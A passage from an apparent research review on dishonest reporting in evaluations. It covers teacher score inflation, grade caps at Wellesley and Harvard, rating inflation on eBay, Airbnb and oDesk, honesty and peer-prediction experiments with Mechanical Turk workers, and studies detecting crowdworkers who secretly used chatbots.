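| Bonus for good results (offered or not offered) | 41.3% | 44.2% |

None of these pressures increased score inflation much, and teachers inflated scores less where a bonus was at stake. They also raised 37.3% of narrowly failing scores on optional exams that students didn't need to graduate. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably acted mainly out of altruism, to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

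They reach that conclusion largely by ruling out other motives, and they didn't know who had marked which exam. But other patterns fit the conclusion. Within a school, students with poor behaviour or many absences were less likely to get the extra points, so teachers seem to have used what they knew about the student. Inflation was also tied to particular groups of teachers. Its rate persisted from one three-year period to the next in subjects where the same teachers stayed at a school, but hardly persisted where all of them had left.

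A teacher who raises a 63 to a 65 wants to change a decision on the student's behalf, so this is partly an outcome motive. It is hard to separate from the relationship motive, because the teacher may also want to avoid an unhappy conversation with a student they know.

Teachers elsewhere have manipulated scores for less altruistic reasons. Dee and colleagues cite Jacob and Levitt (2003), who found cheating on tests in about 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms and showed that its frequency responded strongly to small changes in incentives. In southern Italy, Angrist, Battistin and Vuri (2017) traced manipulated scores to teachers who avoided the work of copying answer sheets properly.

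### What stopped it

In February 2011 *The Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. In May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed. New York City then had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central sites. About half of the city's high schools tried this in June 2012, and the rest adopted it by June 2013. The next table shows the share of near-failures that teachers lifted over the 65 mark.

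| June exams | Rules | Schools that went first | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local marking, second marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Local marking, no second marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | about 0% | about 0% |

Students' work can't have changed enough in a year to explain the drop in 2011. The ban on re-marking probably explains most of it, because teachers who saw that an exam was two points short could no longer go back to look for two more. Bad publicity may have contributed, but it can't explain the difference between the two groups in 2012, when all schools had the same publicity and the same ban. The city didn't choose the first group at random, but Dee and colleagues found no major differences between the groups' students.

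Teachers stopped inflating scores when they marked strangers' exams, but those marking exams from their own school still helped about one in eight students who would otherwise have narrowly failed. Central marking also made markers easier to supervise, so distance from the student may be only part of the reason.

Misreporting a score out of kindness can hurt the student it is meant to help. Inflating a student's score raised their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered their chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points, apparently because some students moved on without having learned the basics.

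Teachers in Sweden have similar discretion in grading important tests. Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, found the same kind of bunching in mathematics scores. Teachers tended to help students who had "a bad test day", and didn't discriminate by gender or immigrant background. According to Dee and colleagues, the Swedish students whose scores were inflated got half a year to a year more education.

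The bad-day pattern makes it harder to say whether a report is sincere. A teacher who has watched a student do well all year may think that the true test score understates what the student knows. Raising the score misreports the test result but may accurately report the teacher's opinion of the student. An examiner who wants only the test result should regard this as misreporting, but an employer who wants to know how good the student is at mathematics might prefer the inflated score.

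### What strict grading costs a professor

Without a pass mark, there is no cut-off where inflated grades pile up, so researchers need a rule that changes grading in some places and not in others. Wellesley College introduced one in autumn 2004. The average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students could no longer exceed 3.33 (a B+) unless the professor explained why in writing.

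Science and economics departments already graded below that level, while most humanities and other social science departments graded above it. Butcher and colleagues compared how the two groups changed, using about 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008. A college-wide change, such as stronger incoming students, should have affected both groups.

Average grades in the high-grading departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the other departments. The share of straight A's fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Professors mostly replaced A's with B's and did not give very low grades more often.

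A cap would lower grades whether or not the old ones were honest, so the fall doesn't measure misreporting. Better evidence is that students with the lowest scores on tests of verbal or quantitative skills lost about 0.3 points, nearly twice the average. If professors had been unable to tell their students apart, the cap should have lowered strong and weak students' grades about equally. They seem to have been able to see differences that their earlier grades had hidden. Butcher and colleagues mention the alternative that pressure over grades made some groups of students perform worse.

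The cap also shows why a professor acting alone might hesitate to grade strictly. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by almost a fifth, and the number of students majoring in those departments fell by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which were exempt from the cap, didn't fall, so the subjects hadn't simply become less popular.

Students also rated the affected professors 0.11 points lower on a four-point scale. The share who would "strongly recommend" their professor fell by 5 percentage points, from 61%. Some students may have been punishing professors for low marks, while others may have sincerely thought less of a course that went badly for them. Students had to submit their ratings to see their final grades promptly, so most were probably reacting to marks they got during the term or to the cap itself.

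### Harvard's faculty describe a race to the bottom

At Harvard, A's made up 24% of undergraduate grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025). Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, surveyed students and staff in the summer of 2025. About half of the faculty who responded said they couldn't award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty.

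If we take them literally, half of these instructors admitted to strategic misreporting. They blamed pressure from students who challenged their grades and from the college, which had urged staff to remember how stressed students were. They also said that popular courses brought jobs for graduate students and sometimes new posts for the department. Some feared that strict grading would lower their scores on student evaluations and hurt their careers. Harvard's analysis found that grades predicted those scores only weakly, but a mistaken fear can still affect grading.

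Claybaugh chose survey respondents who could speak for others, such as directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses, rather than sampling at random. Some of them may have been describing drift in what grades mean. One said that an A could reward anything from outstanding to reasonably satisfactory work. If everyone on campus understands that, an instructor who gives an A for satisfactory work deceives nobody there, though an employer who reads the student handbook might still be misled.

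Better work could explain part of the rise. Students reported spending 6.3 hours a week outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But nearly all the faculty surveyed thought grades didn't match the quality of students' work. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading also points out in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) that the handbook reserves an A for work of "extraordinary distinction". If everyone's work improved, the standard for extraordinary work should rise too, so better work wouldn't justify giving most students an A.

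The best evidence that instructors could have graded differently came soon after Claybaugh's report. Fox News, citing Harvard's student newspaper, says that the share of A's fell by nearly 7 percentage points and that the newspaper attributed the drop to the report. No cap was yet in force, and students are unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly. However, Claybaugh had also recommended more seated exams, which tend to spread grades out, so some instructors may have measured their students differently without becoming more candid.

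The subcommittee described inflation as a collective-action problem, meaning that everyone would benefit from a change that nobody wants to make alone. An instructor who grades strictly while colleagues don't will lose students to them, as the Wellesley departments did. Urging restraint would therefore disadvantage the first instructors to comply.

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of A's from autumn 2027 (Harvard FAS, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). In a course with $n$ students, an instructor may give at most $0.2n + 4$ A's, which allows six in a seminar of ten and 24 in a lecture course of 100. With the extra four per course, about a third of all grades could still be A's.

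The faculty also changed how Harvard awards honours. Grades had bunched so tightly that the cut-off for the highest honours in 2025 was an average of 3.989 out of 4. Harvard will instead average each student's percentile rank in their courses. A student who is $r$th from the bottom in a class of $n$ gets a rank of

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

An instructor can't raise everyone's rank, because one student moves up only if another moves down. Grading the whole class generously therefore no longer affects honours, although favouring one student still does.

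Even with a cap on A's, grades can differ from what instructors believe. An instructor who thinks half the class did extraordinary work will have to give some of those students lower grades. There is also no limit on A-minuses, so instructors may become lenient with those instead. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) writes that the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% to 66% in ten years. Rinard voted for the cap, but wants everyone who does truly excellent work to still be able to get an A-minus.

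The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) describes performance classes that are replacing "vibes-based" grades with more concrete measures before the cap begins, and others that may drop letter grades. Caps haven't always lasted. At Wellesley, average grades in the affected departments rose slightly above the limit within two years. Claybaugh notes that the faculties of Wellesley and Princeton, which also had a cap, later voted to remove their caps.

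### Executives who admit to shading appraisals

Managers have described their own misreporting in more detail than Harvard's professors have. In *Behind the Mask* (1987), Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed 60 senior executives from seven large organisations about how they appraised their staff. The executives readily said accuracy wasn't always their aim and they adjusted ratings on purpose.

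Some managers said they had raised a rating to avoid a confrontation, to get someone a bigger pay rise, or to keep a bad year out of a permanent file. Others had protected an employee with personal problems, or praised a difficult one so that another department would take them. Managers also described lowering ratings, for example to shock someone into working harder or to build a case for dismissal.

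Most of these reasons fit the relationship motive. However, a manager who overrates a difficult employee to get rid of them has an outcome motive, and this harms the department that takes the employee. The ratings are lenient in both cases, so someone who studied only the ratings could not tell the two motives apart.

Unlike score patterns, interviews can reveal what raters think they are doing. It seems safe to believe that these executives sometimes wrote false appraisals, because admitting it does them little credit. Their accounts also show that a rater can knowingly misreport for reasons an outsider would not guess.

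But we can't infer from these confessions how often managers do this. The executives weren't a random sample of managers, and Longenecker and colleagues had no record of what each one sincerely thought of each employee. People also tend to rationalize their decisions afterwards. An executive may describe a rating as a shrewd tactic when they had filled in the form in a hurry, or may have liked the employee more at the time than they now remember. The Harvard survey has the same weaknesses, but grades at Harvard did fall after the dean publicly called for stricter grading.

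### Removing the fear of retaliation online

Online marketplaces have redesigned their rating systems several times to get franker answers, and these changes can show what raters were afraid of. eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other in public. A buyer who complained about a broken camera risked a bad rating in return, even if they had paid on time.

In 2007 eBay added ratings that only buyers could give, and showed them only as anonymous averages. It later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. In *Engineering Trust* (2013), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied feedback on eBay and then ran laboratory markets to compare possible designs. Participants used the traditional two-way system, a blind version that revealed both ratings at the same time, or a version that added one-way ratings by buyers. The experimenters could see what each seller had delivered, so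 they could tell how well the ratings matched it.

Both alternatives reduced retaliation and made the ratings more accurate. Buyers also became more trusting and the markets more efficient. The laboratory comparison isolates the effect of the rules better than one from eBay itself, where buyers, sellers and goods were changing at the same time as the rules.

Retaliation can't have been the only reason for high ratings on eBay, though. Garg and Johari cite research by Nosko and Tadelis covering 2011 to 2014, when sellers could no longer retaliate with negative ratings. More than 90% of the sellers studied still had at least 98% positive feedback, and more transactions ended in a dispute than in a negative rating. Many buyers who opened a dispute evidently didn't leave a bad rating. Some may have left a false good rating, while others probably left none.

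Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, tested the blind design in a large randomised experiment. Normally, Airbnb published each review immediately, so the second reviewer could read the first review and respond in kind. For the treatment group, it hid both reviews until both people had written one or the deadline had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (2021), found that hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and the exchange of favours, and that ratings fell only slightly as a result.

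The new design also led more people to write reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other person had written. In a separate test, Fradkin and colleagues found that encouraging more guests to review produced more negative reviews, which suggests that dissatisfied guests often stay silent. A fall in average ratings can therefore mean that the same people became franker, or that less satisfied people started writing reviews. Wikipedia members also kept criticism to themselves by avoiding public votes that might offend someone.

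### Sparing the person rated

A rater who has nothing to fear may still not want to damage someone's livelihood. According to research by Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited by Garg and Johari, an eBay seller's weekly sales were typically growing by 5% before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it.

Filippas, Horton and Golden studied this problem in *Reputation Inflation* (2018), using data from oDesk, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and translation. Average public ratings rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years. Better work by freelancers couldn't explain the whole rise.

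The researchers argue that giving bad feedback is harder for a client than giving good feedback, and harder still when it would do the freelancer more harm. As ratings rise, a bad one becomes rarer and does more damage, so clients become even more reluctant to give one. Eventually, nearly every freelancer may get top marks, whatever their work is like.

oDesk responded by also asking clients for private feedback, which the freelancer wouldn't see. The same client now rated the same job twice, once in public and once in private. This removes most of the innocent explanations for a difference, because the client's taste, harshness and experience of the work are the same both times. Clients were substantially more candid in private. Their private answers also predicted how clients would rate the freelancer in future better than their public ones did.

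Some of the difference could come from the wording of the questions, since a client can sincerely think that someone did the job well and still not want to hire them again. But wording wouldn't explain why the private answers predicted later performance better. At least some clients gave public ratings that were more favorable than their real opinions.

Raters stay frank in private only while their ratings don't harm the people being rated. Garg and Johari studied the same marketplace, which eventually combined private ratings into a score that future clients could see. By the time of their test, private ratings were high too. Garg and Johari also mention that after the marketplace introduced a new numerical rating, the average rose by about 0.3 stars over a period about as long as their test.

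### Changing the words on the scale

Garg and Johari studied a different remedy, making leniency feel more like lying. They analysed an experiment in which the marketplace added a question to the form clients fill in after a job and randomly varied the wording. Some clients gave a number, while others chose from adjectives such as "Fantastic!" or phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired". Most of the options were positive, so a client could choose a lower one without insulting anyone.

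The idea fits the evidence from die-roll experiments that people dislike both lying and looking dishonest. A client who gives five stars for mediocre work needn't feel dishonest, because five stars has come to mean "acceptable", but calling the same freelancer the best they have ever hired is plainly untrue.

When clients rated with numbers, 80.6% of freelancers got the highest rating, compared with fewer than 35.8% on each of the verbal scales. Clients who gave the top verbal rating were also up to 30.8% more likely to rehire the freelancer during the test than clients who gave the top number. Clients evidently knew more about the quality of the work than they showed in their numerical ratings.

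The fall from 80.6% to under 35.8% is better evidence of how far the meaning of five stars had drifted than of how many clients misreported. "Best Freelancer I've Hired" sets a higher standard than five stars, and a client can sincerely believe that a freelancer deserves five stars but isn't the best they've hired. The fall therefore doesn't mean that 45% of clients had been lying.

Removing the fear of retaliation seems to have reduced inflation less than changing the wording did. Ratings on Airbnb fell only slightly when guests and hosts could no longer respond to each other's reviews, and feedback on eBay stayed overwhelmingly positive after sellers could no longer retaliate. Removing the wish to spare someone had a larger effect where researchers could measure it. Clients were more candid when the freelancer wouldn't see the answer, and New York's teachers stopped raising scores that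 fell just short of a pass when they marked strangers' exams. These results use different scales, so the effects can't be ranked exactly. Central marking, for example, eliminated inflation near a pass mark, but nobody knows whether it also made markers stricter with everyone else.

The verbal ratings didn't rise during the test, which is encouraging because the earlier numerical rating had risen over a similar period. But public ratings on the same marketplace took nine years to reach 4.8 stars, and "Fantastic!" could also come to mean "acceptable" if clients learned that anything less made freelancers lose work.

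## Experiments on honesty and pay among crowdworkers

The main temptation for a worker who labels photographs for a stranger is to misreport for pay. The worker usually wants to earn money quickly, and has no rival to mark down and no student or colleague to protect.

### How crowdwork pays

On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a company or researcher, known as a requester, posts a batch of small tasks with a fixed fee for each, often a few cents. Workers choose tasks and submit answers, which the requester approves or rejects. The requester pays the fee for each approved answer and can add a bonus. A rejection means the worker loses the fee and has a lower approval rate, which can exclude them from future tasks because many requesters only admit workers whose rate is above 90% or 95%.

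If a requester pays 5 cents per photograph and approves the answers, a worker who studies each photograph for 30 seconds earns $6 an hour, while one who clicks after five seconds earns $36. Doubling the fee doubles both figures, so careful work still earns only one-sixth as much. This may be why Mason and Watts (2009) found that MTurk workers who were offered higher fees did more tasks but didn't do them better.

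The risk of rejection discourages workers from rushing, but requesters often have no correct answers to check against. Many instead send the same item to several workers and reject any answer that disagrees with the majority. If four workers label a message as spam and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may not be paid. This catches some random clicking. But like the reward once proposed for telescope reviewers who matched the consensus, it also gives workers a reason to hide unusual opinions.

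Workers have reason to worry about unfair rejection. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018), in *Can reputation discipline the gig economy?*, point out that MTurk's requesters may refuse to pay and still keep the work. They found that requesters with good reputations paid effective wages about 40% higher. Even a careful worker may therefore prefer to give the answer a requester seems likely to accept, rather than the one the worker believes is right.

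Crowdworkers rarely have a reason to influence the outcome. They often don't know what their labels are for, they label the same items as several other people, and they never see the result. Their misreports should therefore lean towards the quickest or safest answer rather than towards a decision they want.

### Die rolls on Mechanical Turk

In *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (2011), Suri, Goldstein and Mason had MTurk workers roll a die at home and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Workers who reported a single roll gave 3.91 on average, whereas honest reports would average 3.5. They took about 16% of what they could have gained by lying, so most of them did not lie even though they worked anonymously from home. That 16% is slightly below the average in the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled.

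Other workers reported 30 rolls each, and their average was 3.57, compared with the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Only three of these 232 workers reported totals too high to be plausible luck, and one of them claimed 30 sixes. With almost 7,000 rolls, the small excess is probably not chance, but it is much smaller than when workers reported a single roll.

A long series makes lying easier to spot, because an honest worker's average over 30 rolls would exceed 4.1 only about 3% of the time. The drop in lying therefore fits the finding that people want to look honest. Workers may still have told milder lies, since someone who added half a point per roll on average would report a mean of about 4.0 and attract no suspicion.

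Die-roll experiments also can't reliably detect workers who misreport to save effort. Rolling a die 30 times is tedious, and a worwho invented 30 plausible numbers instead might report an average close to the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

Asking workers to promise honesty seems to do little. In *Deterring cheating in online environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) gave 2,378 MTurk workers a task on which they could detect cheating directly. An honour code barely reduced cheating, whereas a stern warning about the consequences cut it roughly in half. The warning probably worked because it made the risk of losing money more vivid, though some workers may also have learned from it that the requester minded cheating.

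### Claiming to be someone else

Many paid studies are open only to people such as smokers or owners of a particular product, and researchers usually have to rely on workers to say whether they qualify. A worker who falsely claims to qualify earns the fee for the whole study, which is worth far more than the few seconds saved by skipping a photograph.

Workers describe themselves consistently when nothing depends on the answer. Of 207 MTurk workers who took part in two studies from a group of five, only one gave a different gender, age, education or income the second time. Workers could have told the same lie twice, but they had little reason to lie.

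Crowdworkers are less reliable when their answers determine whether they qualify for a study. In four MTurk studies, Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to qualify. Some studies announced who was eligible. In others, workers could infer it because the researchers had already turned them away once or because they had seen similar studies. Keeping the criterion secret therefore only partly solves the problem.

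Even a low rate of lying can ruin a study of a rare group. Suppose a screening question asks 1,000 workers whether they own a product, and 20 of them do. If 5% of the other 980 lie, 49 impostors enter the study. They make up 71% of the participants, even though more than 95% of the workers answered honestly.

According to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised experiment that offered people $5, $10 or $20 to take part in a survey requiring a particular flu-shot history. In a control group, where the answer did not affect eligibility, 52.2% reported that history. From such comparisons, the researchers estimated that between 10% and 23% of participants lied when doing so could get them into the paid survey.

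About half of the participants didn't need to lie to qualify. If the estimates are shares of everyone in the survey, as Lab Manager reports, then roughly a fifth to a half of those who could gain from lying did so. One of the researchers writes in Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* that payment caused deception but the amount didn't matter, and the die-roll experiments found the same.

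Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study open only to MTurk workers who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Almost 900 workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when the researchers asked for a screenshot as proof. Some who left may have been real reviewers who didn't want the bother or didn't want to reveal their Yelp account, so the share of impostors was probably lower than the 96% who quit.

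### Paying workers to agree

If a requester asks whether a comment is offensive, there may be no correct answer, and the requester cannot directly observe what the worker really thought. Economists and computer scientists have tried to solve this problem with peer prediction, which pays workers according to how their answers relate to other workers' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first such scheme in 2005.

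Suppose two workers separately read the same comment and report whether they find it offensive. Each earns $1.50 if their reports match and $0.10 if they don't. Half of all comments are nasty and half are mild. On average, 70% of people find a nasty comment offensive, and 20% find a mild one offensive. Both workers know these figures, but neither knows which kind they are reading.

A worker who finds the comment offensive can work out that it is probably nasty (the chance is 78%). That makes it 59% likely that the other worker found it offensive too. If the other worker is honest, the average payment for reporting "offensive" is

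$$0.10 + 1.40 \times 0.589 \approx 0.92$$

The next table gives the average payment for each possible report, still assuming that the other worker is honest.

| The worker's own impression | Pay for reporting it | Pay for reporting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | $0.92 | $0.68 |
| Not offensive | $1.03 | $0.57 |

Honesty pays best in both rows because the worker's own impression is evidence of what the other worker saw. Neither worker can earn more by lying while the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the requester doesn't need to know the right answers to achieve it.

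But the same payments support other equilibria. If both workers always report "not offensive" without reading the comment, their reports always match and each earns $1.50 per comment. Honest workers would average only $0.98, because they sometimes disagree. If one worker instead truthfully reports an offensive comment, that worker gets $0.10. Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports contain no information about the comments.

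Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium. Miller and colleagues had expected workers to be honest anyway, because workers have few chances to communicate and many people prefer telling the truth. Nobody tested this expectation for years.

### Trick or treat

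Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this with 1,988 American MTurk workers, who played 861 short online games. In the game's story, a group of children visit a house on Halloween. Each child secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears, and a clown then pays them according to what they claim to have received. The house is equally likely to be one of two types, and the children don't know which. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at one type and 70% at the other.

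The house stands for the comment in the example above, and the candy for a worker's impression of it. Players stayed in the same group for all 20 or 30 rounds of a game. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of everyone's earlier claims. Each player received $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average earnings per round.

Gao and colleagues tested four forms of peer prediction. Two had three players and rewarded a claim that matched another player's. One of these paid most for matching on M&M's, and the other paid the same for matching on either candy. The other two forms had four players and paid most for agreeing with some of the others but not all of them, so that unanimous answers would be unstable or badly paid. Another group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, whatever they claimed.

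| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 5% |
| Matching pays, both equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | under 4% |
| Unanimity is unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | none |
| Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | none |

Workers quickly found the uninformative answers. When claiming M&M's paid the most, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of which candy they had rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players claimed M&M's in every round, and another third switched to doing so during the game.

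Paying the same for either candy was meant to leave players unsure which answer to settle on, but in 36% of these games everyone ended up claiming gummy bears. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of the candy, and players said afterwards that they had deliberately chosen the answer others were more likely to give.

The two complicated rules prevented unanimous answers but didn't make the players honest. When unanimity paid only 15 cents, fewer than 2% of games ended in unanimous answers, and players earned an average of 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest. When unanimity was unstable, more than half the players at some point used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded.

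Two-thirds of the players on flat pay reported their candy truthfully in every round, compared with 15% to 20% under the three peer-prediction rules for which Gao and colleagues give a figure.

Gao and colleagues had to infer players' strategies from their reports to reach these figures, because a player who receives gummy bears and claims gummy bears may be honest or may claim them every time. They fitted a statistical model in which each player has a hidden strategy that can change between rounds, then estimated each player's most likely sequence of strategies. A simpler method, which checked whether a group's claims stayed consistent with an equilibrium until the end, gave almost the same results for the games that settled on an equilibrium.

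### What the candy game leaves out

The flat-pay players were alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so they had nobody to imitate. The comparison with them therefore does not isolate the effect of pay. A group that received flat pay but could see one another's claims would have separated that effect from the effect of playing with others.

Some players also misreported when they had nothing to gain. A third of those on flat pay weren't consistently truthful, and Gao and colleagues found four strategies in this group, one of which was to claim the opposite candy almost every time. Curiosity or boredom may therefore explain some of the false claims in the other games, but they can't explain why so many groups converged on the best-paid answer.

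The instructions made lying unusually easy by telling players that they could claim either candy and that the clown could not check, and by avoiding words such as "lying". Workers who label real comments for a real employer may feel that giving a false answer is wrong, and may fear having their work rejected. Playing with the same people for 20 rounds also helped groups coordinate, whereas workers on ordinary labelling tasks usually can't see each other's answers.

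Most importantly, honesty took no effort, because the players could see which candy they had. Flat pay works well there, but peer prediction is meant partly for tasks where workers have to read or think before they know what they believe. On those tasks, workers on flat pay can save time by clicking at random. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may suit such tasks better, and that it may do harm when reporting honestly takes about as much effort as reporting strategically.

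*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) describes an earlier experiment with a more laborious task. Shaw, Horton and Chen asked MTurk workers to answer questions about the content of a website and compared more than a dozen social and financial incentives. Most made little difference to accuracy, but the ones that helped combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer.

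One of these used a description of the Bayesian truth serum, a form of peer prediction. Workers give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and the scheme rewards answers that are, in Neville and Williams's words, "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. Gao and colleagues point out that Shaw and colleagues used the scheme but didn't set out to evaluate it. Workers may have answered more accurately because the instructions made them think harder, or because they believed the researchers could detect a lie.

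The truth serum also seems to have encouraged candour in a survey of psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012). Psychologists who answered under it admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did. Few scientists would falsely confess to bad practice for a small reward, so the extra admissions were probably sincere. But the survey was anonymous, and respondents had no repeated rounds in which to learn which answers paid best.

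### Newer schemes and their weak points

One way to stop workers from always giving the same answer is to use several tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 to compare how often two workers agree about the same item with how often their answers agree across different items. The reward depends on the difference:

$$\text{reward} \propto P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on different items})$$

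With the comments described earlier, honest workers agree 63% of the time about the same comment and 50.5% of the time about two different ones, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Workers who always report "not offensive" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so the difference is zero and they earn nothing. Workers who click at random also earn nothing.

Workers who coordinate can still get around this. Suppose half of the comments contain an exclamation mark and both workers call exactly those comments offensive. Their labels would match 100% of the time on the same comment and 50% of the time on different comments, a difference of 50 points. They would earn four times as much as honest workers without judging whether any comment was offensive. Strangers are unlikely to choose the same rule by chance, but workers who discuss tasks on a forum might agree on one.

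Kong and colleagues instead designed payments meant to make honesty the natural equilibrium to choose. The candy game gives some reason to doubt that such payments work, because its last payment rule made honesty much more profitable than unanimous answers, yet no game ended with everyone honest. People won't be persuaded by a payment rule unless they understand why honesty earns them more, and most workers may be unable to follow a rule subtle enough to remove the bad equilibria.

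Most schemes guarantee that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough to reward honesty if pay rises in proportion to the score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) observe that employers usually prefer other arrangements. Suppose an honest worker scores 20 half the time and 100 the other half, while a worker who plays safe always scores 55. The honest worker has the higher average (60), but if the employer pays a bonus for any score above 50, the honest worker gets it only half the time, while the safe worker always does.

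They therefore proposed a stricter standard: honesty must give workers at least as good a chance as dishonesty of clearing any threshold the employer might set. They found that no existing scheme naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for yes-or-no questions. Their result is a mathematical guarantee about incentives and doesn't show whether workers would respond to them.

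Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, question another common assumption, that a worker has a "yes" or "no" in mind. Someone may find one comment slightly rude and another vile, and has to decide how bad a comment must be to count as "offensive". The researchers show that payment rules which reward honesty in the yes-or-no model don't necessarily do so when workers set a threshold, because they may gain by moving it. A worker who adopts a stricter idea of "offensive" because it pays is misreporting, but would be very hard to catch.

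Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested a scheme designed to be simple. Participants chose whether to acquire information at a cost before answering a yes-or-no question, then bet on whether "yes" answers would be more or less common than previously expected. Someone whose own information points to "yes" should bet on more, since others have probably learned something similar. The scheme motivated people to acquire information in one experiment and to reveal it in another. Unlike the candy game, these experiments test the case where an honest answer takes effort.

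### When a bonus for honesty backfires

Whether paying workers for agreement encourages honesty depends on what they expect each other to do. For example, the two workers who judge comments for $1.50 or 10 cents could either read the comments and answer honestly or always report "not offensive".

| Payment and the other worker's behaviour | Average gain or loss from honesty |
|---|---|
| Flat fee, whatever the other worker does | $0 |
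| Agreement bonus, other worker honest | +$0.11 |
| Agreement bonus, other worker always reports "not offensive" | −$0.63 |

A worker has to be about 85% sure that their partner is honest before honesty pays. If reading the comment takes effort worth more than 11 cents, honesty doesn't pay even when the worker is certain of the partner's honesty, unless the worker also dislikes giving a false answer. With a flat fee, that dislike only has to outweigh the effort of reading, but with an agreement bonus and a partner who never reads, it also has to outweigh a loss of 63 cents.

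Agreement bonuses are therefore riskiest where honesty is easy and workers can see or guess a popular answer, because most people would have told the truth for a flat fee. They are more likely to help where the task is laborious and workers can't observe one another. Even there, rejecting answers that disagree with the majority has the same weakness as an explicit bonus, since workers can often guess the majority's answer without forming an opinion. Requesters can avoid this problem if they can check some answers against known correct ones and workers can't tell which tasks are being checked.

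## Observed cheating on crowdwork platforms

Since late 2022, crowdworkers have been able to give laborious tasks to a chatbot and still collect the fee. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) paid MTurk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They estimated that workers had used chatbots to help write 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries they analysed.

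A commercial detector recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries that people had written years earlier. Their detector classified about 99% of new examples correctly. The lower estimate counts only the summaries that it rated as almost certainly generated by ChatGPT.

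Keystroke records provided a check on false alarms. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still label all five correctly about 13% of the time. Better evidence comes from 13 summaries containing pasted text that barely overlapped with the abstract and so most likely came from a chatbot. The detector flagged ten of them.

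A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). About a third of the summaries again seemed to be AI-written. Nobody had told these workers to avoid AI, so many may have thought it was allowed, and the researchers warn against treating all AI use as cheating.

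A follow-up experiment with 720 workers tested ways to prevent AI use. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Across the whole experiment, the strictest checks caught 31 people who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 admitted using ChatGPT. The denials look more like deliberate deception than the AI use does, though a few may have been true.

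### Later estimates, from 1% to 84%

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They paid $1.25 on both platforms and admitted only American workers with approval rates above 98%. They suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) of using AI, and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%).

The researchers flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. A single paste wasn't enough, because almost a third of all respondents copied or pasted at least once. Someone who drafts answers in a separate document could still be flagged by mistake. Careless workers might also say they had used AI when they hadn't, but this could explain at most two of the 41 cases on MTurk, because the others were also flagged for pasting.

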